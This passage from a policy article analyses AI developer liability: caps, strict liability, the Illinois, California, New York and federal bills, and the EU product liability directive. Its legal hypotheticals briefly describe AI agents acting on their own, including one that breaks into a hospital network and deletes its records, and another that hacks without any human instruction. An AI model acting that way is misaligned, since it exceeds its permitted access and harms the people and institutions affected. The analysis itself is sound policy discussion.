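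However, a low cap for open-weight models would encourage open release, which is the hardest kind to reverse. Ramakrishnan warns that victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used, so strict liability might also discourage open release less than critics expect.

Liability does not cover some of the indirect risks of open release. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a dangerous model. No court would hold Meta liable for the resulting harm. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open release directly.

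### Moving abroad and competing with China

Developers could also move to countries with weaker liability laws. In *The limits of liability*, Weil concedes that this is a problem for any strict national policy. A company that moved abroad would still be liable for injuring Americans, but victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets in the United States.

Moving abroad would do little to protect the largest American developers from liability unless they also gave up their American customers and property. A developer with data centers in Texas and customers in New York has plenty of assets that a court could seize, wherever its headquarters are. Relocation is more plausible for a new company that has not built anything yet.

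Competition from China is harder to deal with. If liability slowed American developers by six months and Chinese developers carried on, the United States could lose part of its lead without avoiding all the danger. Weil suggests a treaty under which the two countries would enforce each other's court judgments, but admits it may not be feasible. Ramakrishnan writes that if American developers publish fewer open-weight models, other countries may build their technology on Chinese models instead, and the United States may have less influence over global standards for AI. But publishing open-weight models also lets foreign armies and intelligence agencies use them.

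A cap would narrow the cost gap between American and Chinese developers but could not close it. A Chinese company with no American assets effectively has a liability limit of zero in the United States, and any cap that allowed American victims to be compensated would have to be higher than that.

### Should developers get a shield?

In 2025, Dean Ball wrote in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that innovative technologies very often have limited liability. Ball listed COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers and social media, and warned that tort liability could end the rapid progress of the software industry. Ramakrishnan also cites vaccines as a product that liability probably drove from the market. After Congress shielded the manufacturers, research flourished and several new vaccines won approval.

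The vaccine case fits the argument well, because a vaccine also protects people who never pay for it. Ball's list as a whole is weaker evidence, because it leaves out industries that innovated without special protection and industries that had protection but did not thrive. American nuclear power has had a liability cap since 1957, yet Weil writes that regulation almost entirely stifled its development. The launch example is also less clear than it seems, since the insurance a launch company must carry does not cap what it owes the public.

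Ball calls the status quo the riskiest choice for developers, because judges could expand liability without any new law. As a compromise, Ball suggests that developers could accept a central regulator in return for protection from lawsuits, or earn that protection by following industry standards. Ball also suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and each customer.

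A reader of the newsletter objected that contracts do not help a bystander who never agreed to one. If a careless developer injures that person, one of them has to bear the loss, and only the developer could have made the model safer. Ball's contract plan does allow for payments to third parties, but the objection still applies because the bystander would have no say in the terms.

Ball's formal proposal, the opt-in certification plan, is narrower than a general exemption because it would still allow claims under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental laws. According to another issue of Hyperdimensional, Google would probably still be liable if it managed a data center badly and the center exploded and damaged nearby property. Ball also offers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer is not liable but victims could try to prove otherwise. Lawmakers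 could extend that presumption to all tort claims.

Supporters of stricter liability would also allow some exceptions. Weil and Arnold accept that limiting liability may be justified where mistaken claims are common, but they oppose broad safe harbors. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that the rules should vary with the use of AI and the type of harm, with negligence in some settings and strict liability in others. Under that approach, the developer of a hospital's diagnostic tool could get more protection from liability than the developer of an agent with access to the power grid.

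Ball and Weil disagree less about catastrophes than about everyday lawsuits. Ball's contract plan probably would not cover catastrophes by itself. Ball also thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks. Ball suggests addressing these risks with technical standards or a collective insurance system like the nuclear industry's. Weil would instead keep developers fully liable and require them to carry insurance.

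## How recent laws and bills treat the largest AI harms

Illinois considered shielding developers from liability for AI disasters, while several bills in Congress would make it easier to sue them. The European Union has rewritten its liability rules. None of these measures is known to set a liability cap that rises with the harm. They differ mainly in how a developer's maximum payment changes as the harm grows.

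| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum payment as the harm grows |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not enacted | Falls to zero for most disasters |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Fines stay the same, and ordinary tort law decides damages |
| ARCH Act | Model bill for state legislatures | Rises with the harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate | Rises with the harm |
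| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft in the US House | No cap reported |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September | Unknown |
| EU product liability directive | Covers products sold after December 9, 2026 | Rises with the harm, for some kinds of loss |

### The Illinois shield

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They included attacks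 with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone make.

The shield comes close to full immunity for harm above a threshold. Suppose a careless developer's model kills people without damaging property or injuring anyone else, and courts award $2 million for each death. The developer would owe $198 million if 99 people died but nothing if 100 did.

The exception for reckless developers would help victims only if they could prove recklessness, which usually means showing that the developer knew about a serious danger and ignored it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not commonly require such proof against companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that the bill set the bar "very low" for developers. A developer's own safety documents might sometimes help victims, because a jury might find it reckless to describe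 a danger in a published protocol and then skip the promised precautions.

The publication requirement was also easy to meet. Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the safety plans. A developer could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Those options would at least involve standards the developer had not written for itself.

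OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a shift for the company, which had mostly opposed restrictive bills rather than supported permissive ones.

SB 3444 would have left reckless developers liable, and its shield did not cover smaller accidents. Anthropic, which opposed the bill, overstated the shield when it called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Weil criticized the bill more precisely, telling Munis that developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

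Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. As Munis describes it, the bill would not have added liability for catastrophes that killed adults. The two companies therefore disagreed about whether to remove existing liability for disasters, but neither was promoting an Illinois bill that would increase it.

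SB 3444 was still in committee in April, and experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass. On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed another bill, SB 315, which requires developers to report on safety and submit to audits. According to Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. OpenAI had changed which bill it was promoting, but a company can support audits and still want protection from lawsuits.

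### Fines that do not grow with the harm

SB 315 follows two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and the states can fine developers that don't comply. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to also require independent safety audits.

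| Law | Takes effect | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| SB 315 | January 2027 | $3 million, according to Particle News |

New York's legislature originally passed limits ten times as high, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill.

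The limits on fines in these laws and bills don't depend on how much harm occurs. Under SB 53, the fine for a violation, such as failing to report an incident, depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million. If a developer failed to report a danger that later caused $5 billion of damage, the maximum fine would be 0.02% of the loss. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fines in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been larger, but they were based on training cost rather than harm.

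Particle News reports that private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois law, so a victim would have to sue under ordinary tort law.

The disclosure rules could still affect those lawsuits. If a developer published a promise to run a certain test before every release and then skipped the test, the victim could use the promise as evidence of negligence. The audits might provide more evidence of this kind. But a developer that expected lawsuits would have a reason to promise less.

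### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute published its AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, in July 2026. The act's threshold is similar to SB 3444's but has the opposite effect. Above it, developers would be strictly liable, with no limit on damages.

Catastrophic harm under the Future of Life Institute bill includes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
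- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill declares that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. This would settle by statute a question that courts have been reluctant to decide in victims' favor. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

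A threshold for strict liability also creates a jump in what developers owe. A careful developer whose model caused 99 deaths would normally owe nothing under negligence. If the model caused 100, the developer would owe $200 million at $2 million per death. The developer would have an unusually strong reason to keep an accident below the threshold, but this incentive at least encourages less harm, unlike the one in SB 3444.

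The bill also adds up deaths and injuries from separate accidents over any 12-month period, even if they involve different models from the same developer. That could make strict liability apply to everyday mistakes. Suppose 300 million people ask a developer's models for medical advice, and one in every 2 million users dies each year because of a wrong answer. That is 150 deaths a year, enough to pass the threshold. The developer would apparently be strictly liable for all of them, even if the models had saved 1,000 other people. A bill meant for catastrophes could therefore discourage a useful service just because many people used it.

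For published weights, strict liability would cover only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. After that, victims could still sue under other laws, but they might have to prove negligence. These limits make the rule less strict for open-weight models, whose dangers are the hardest to predict.

The ARCH Act uses potential harm only to decide which models it covers. The developer that trained the model must have used more than 10^26 operations, and the model must be capable of causing harm on the scale of the threshold. A court would have to decide whether a model could cause $1 billion of damage, but not whether it could cause $10 billion or $10 trillion. The $1 billion question would usually be easy to answer after a real catastrophe.

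The ARCH Act has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

### Defective AI products

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, listed on Congress.wiki as S. 2937, in September 2025. The bill treats AI systems as products, which would settle whether software is a product or a service, at least for lawsuits under the act.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let victims win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, that it carelessly failed to give adequate warnings, that it broke an explicit promise about the system, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In the last case, the developer would be strictly liable.

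To prove that a design was defective, victims would still usually have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. After a chemical attack, for example, they might show that a filter other companies already used would have blocked the attacker's questions. They would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." If no known design would have been safer, a careful developer might owe nothing.

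The bill would also let courts infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident. Lior describes similar reasoning in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may be able to infer fault without examining the car's data.

The AI LEAD Act sets no maximum on damages, and its definition of harm covers more kinds of loss than negligence law usually does, including financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. The consumer in Ramakrishnan's example who is defrauded by an AI sales agent, and would get nothing under current law, might be able to recover from the developer. Thousands of businesses that lost sales in a long blackout but suffered no physical damage might also be able to recover. Courts would still have to decide whether those losses were too indirect, but the broader definition alone could make the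 damages a developer owes several times larger.

A court could consider a developer's compliance with a safety law but still find its product defective. Breaking such a law would count as proof of a defect for the risks the law was meant to reduce. Under SB 3444, by contrast, a developer that had published the required documents could escape liability for a disaster it carelessly caused.

The bill would also prohibit developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. The ARCH Act would similarly void contracts that make a customer pay for the developer's liability under the act. Both leave less to private bargaining than Weil and Arnold would.

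### One disaster under four measures

In a hypothetical case, an attacker uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon that kills 500 people and causes $5 billion of property damage. At $2 million per death, the losses total $6 billion. The attacker has no money, but the developer could pay in full. The next table assumes that the developer has published all the required documents and that courts accept that the model caused the harm.

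| Measure | Careful developer owes | Careless developer owes | Reckless developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | $0 | $0 | $6 billion |
| SB 53, with ordinary negligence law | $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| AI LEAD Act | $0, or $6 billion if the model was defective | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| ARCH Act | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |

A reckless developer might also owe punitive damages, and any developer that broke the reporting rules could owe a fine.

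SB 3444's liability shield would have helped only developers that were careless but not reckless. Careful developers already aren't liable under negligence law, and reckless ones would have lost the shield. Supporters could reply that a jury might wrongly find a careful developer negligent after 500 deaths. The shield would have protected that developer, but it would also have protected developers that really had been careless.

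If the attack had been ten times as bad, with 5,000 deaths and $50 billion of property damage, each $6 billion in the table would become $60 billion and each zero would still be zero. None of these measures would limit the payment to an amount between zero and $60 billion, but a cap scaled to potential harm would. If the cap were 10% of potential harm and a regulator had estimated the model's potential harm at $100 billion, a careless developer would owe the full $6 billion after the smaller attack but only $10 billion after the larger one.

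### Other proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026. According to the press release on Targeted News Service, the bill is meant to hold developers accountable for harm their AI agents cause. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. For instance, if an agent broke into a hospital's network and deleted its records, the hospital would presumably not have to prove that the developer had tested the agent badly.

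In June, Trahan's office had described a different draft, the Great American AI Act, which would make the leading state rules on transparency and audits national. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) mentions civil penalties and court orders for developers that don't comply. The two drafts could work together, since the Great American AI Act would require precautions and the other draft would compensate victims.

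Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill about hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable in civil and criminal court. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is closer to negligence than to the CLAIM Act's approach, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defense.

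Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of almost 300 pages in March. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes its liability rules, which are much like those in the AI LEAD Act. The draft would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, for not taking part in mandatory federal evaluations. This fine grows with the length of the refusal rather than the amount of harm, and it has a minimum, whereas the state fines have a maximum.

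Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. As Stan reported in September, citing Reuters, a developer could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court, and the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. The reported terms don't cover whether victims could sue a developer that failed in its duty, or for how much.

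The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, for example, would have to introduce it again.

### Limiting liability without a cap

A federal law could reduce developers' liability without setting a dollar limit. Most tort law is state law, and Congress can override it. If a federal AI law blocked negligence suits in state courts and gave victims no other way to sue, the limit on damages would in effect be zero.

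A clause that overrides state law can matter more than a cap on liability. Stan reports that the Senate duty-of-care bill would override state AI laws. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence suits if that means only laws written specifically for AI, such as SB 53, but they might have no claim at all if it also covers tort claims about AI. The senators had not published the wording that would settle this.

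Other bills are clearer. Blackburn's draft would preserve "generally applicable law," including the tort rules that judges have developed. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give victims stronger protection. SB 3444's liability shield would have ended if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if those requirements didn't protect developers from lawsuits.

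### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has not proposed a cap on AI developers' liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's work on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate."

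Taken literally, this is an argument for strict and unlimited liability. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under existing law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful.

The law is especially weak for AI agents that act on their own. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person told an agent to break into anything. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and "no one could be liable under current law."

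The administration has also threatened developers directly. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that a new White House task force on AI warned companies on October 9 to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force did not say what would happen to companies that refused, so the warning gives developers and insurers no amount to plan around.

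### The end of liability caps in EU product law

The European Union has moved away from liability caps. Its original product liability directive, from 1985, made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but let member countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The cap had to be at least €70 million, and Germany set its cap at €85 million.

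A new directive removes that option for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It also explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Models already on the market by that date will generally stay under the old rules.

To see the difference, suppose a defective AI system kills 500 people in Germany, and courts would award €2 million for each death:

| | Old rule in Germany | New directive |
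|---|---|---|
| Total loss from deaths | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Manufacturer owes | €85 million | €1 billion |
| Average per death | €170,000 | €2 million |

The old cap applied only to strict product liability. The families could still have sued for the full €1 billion under German negligence law, but they would have had to show that the manufacturer was at fault.

Under the new directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property and data that the owner uses only for work, so if the disaster also did €5 billion of damage to factories and offices, the owners could not use the directive to recover it. The AI LEAD Act would go further than the European rules by covering businesses and financial losses.

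Victims must still show that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required. Because this can be hard to prove for complex technology, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a defect seems likely but is still excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it.

Under the directive, a manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. If a frontier AI model developed a dangerous ability that no known test could detect, its developer might owe nothing, even though liability is uncapped. Countries can remove this defense for some products, so the outcome may vary across Europe. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

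The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence suits over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Those suits still depend on each country's law.

### If the developer cannot pay

The ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive are the three measures that would let victims recover the most, but none of them requires developers to carry insurance. Under any of them, a bankrupt developer could owe $60 billion and pay almost none of it, though all three give victims other possible sources of compensation.

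The ARCH Act would make every frontier developer that contributed to a dangerous model responsible for the full loss. Suppose one frontier developer publishes a model's weights, another turns them into a more capable model, and the new model causes $6 billion of damage. If the second developer can pay only $2 billion, victims could collect the other $4 billion from the first. The rule would not help victims if one company had built the model alone.

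Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, a business that used its system could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. For example, a hospital that used a bankrupt start-up's diagnostic tool could have to pay for injuries caused by the tool's design, even if the hospital had used it correctly. The ARCH Act instead exempts such businesses from liability under the act, although they could still be liable under other laws.

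Making customers pay could discourage them from buying models from small developers, but it would also give them a reason to ask for proof of insurance before signing a contract. A hospital might insist that a start-up carry $50 million of coverage, which would work like a financial responsibility requirement without a regulator setting the amount. Insurance demands of this kind would not work for a frontier model that could cause trillions of dollars of damage.

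When a developer is based outside the EU, the EU's Product Liability Directive sometimes lets victims sue its authorized representative or the company that imported its product. If nobody who is liable can pay, member countries may choose to compensate victims through an existing fund or a new one, preferably without public money. Each country decides the size of any fund.
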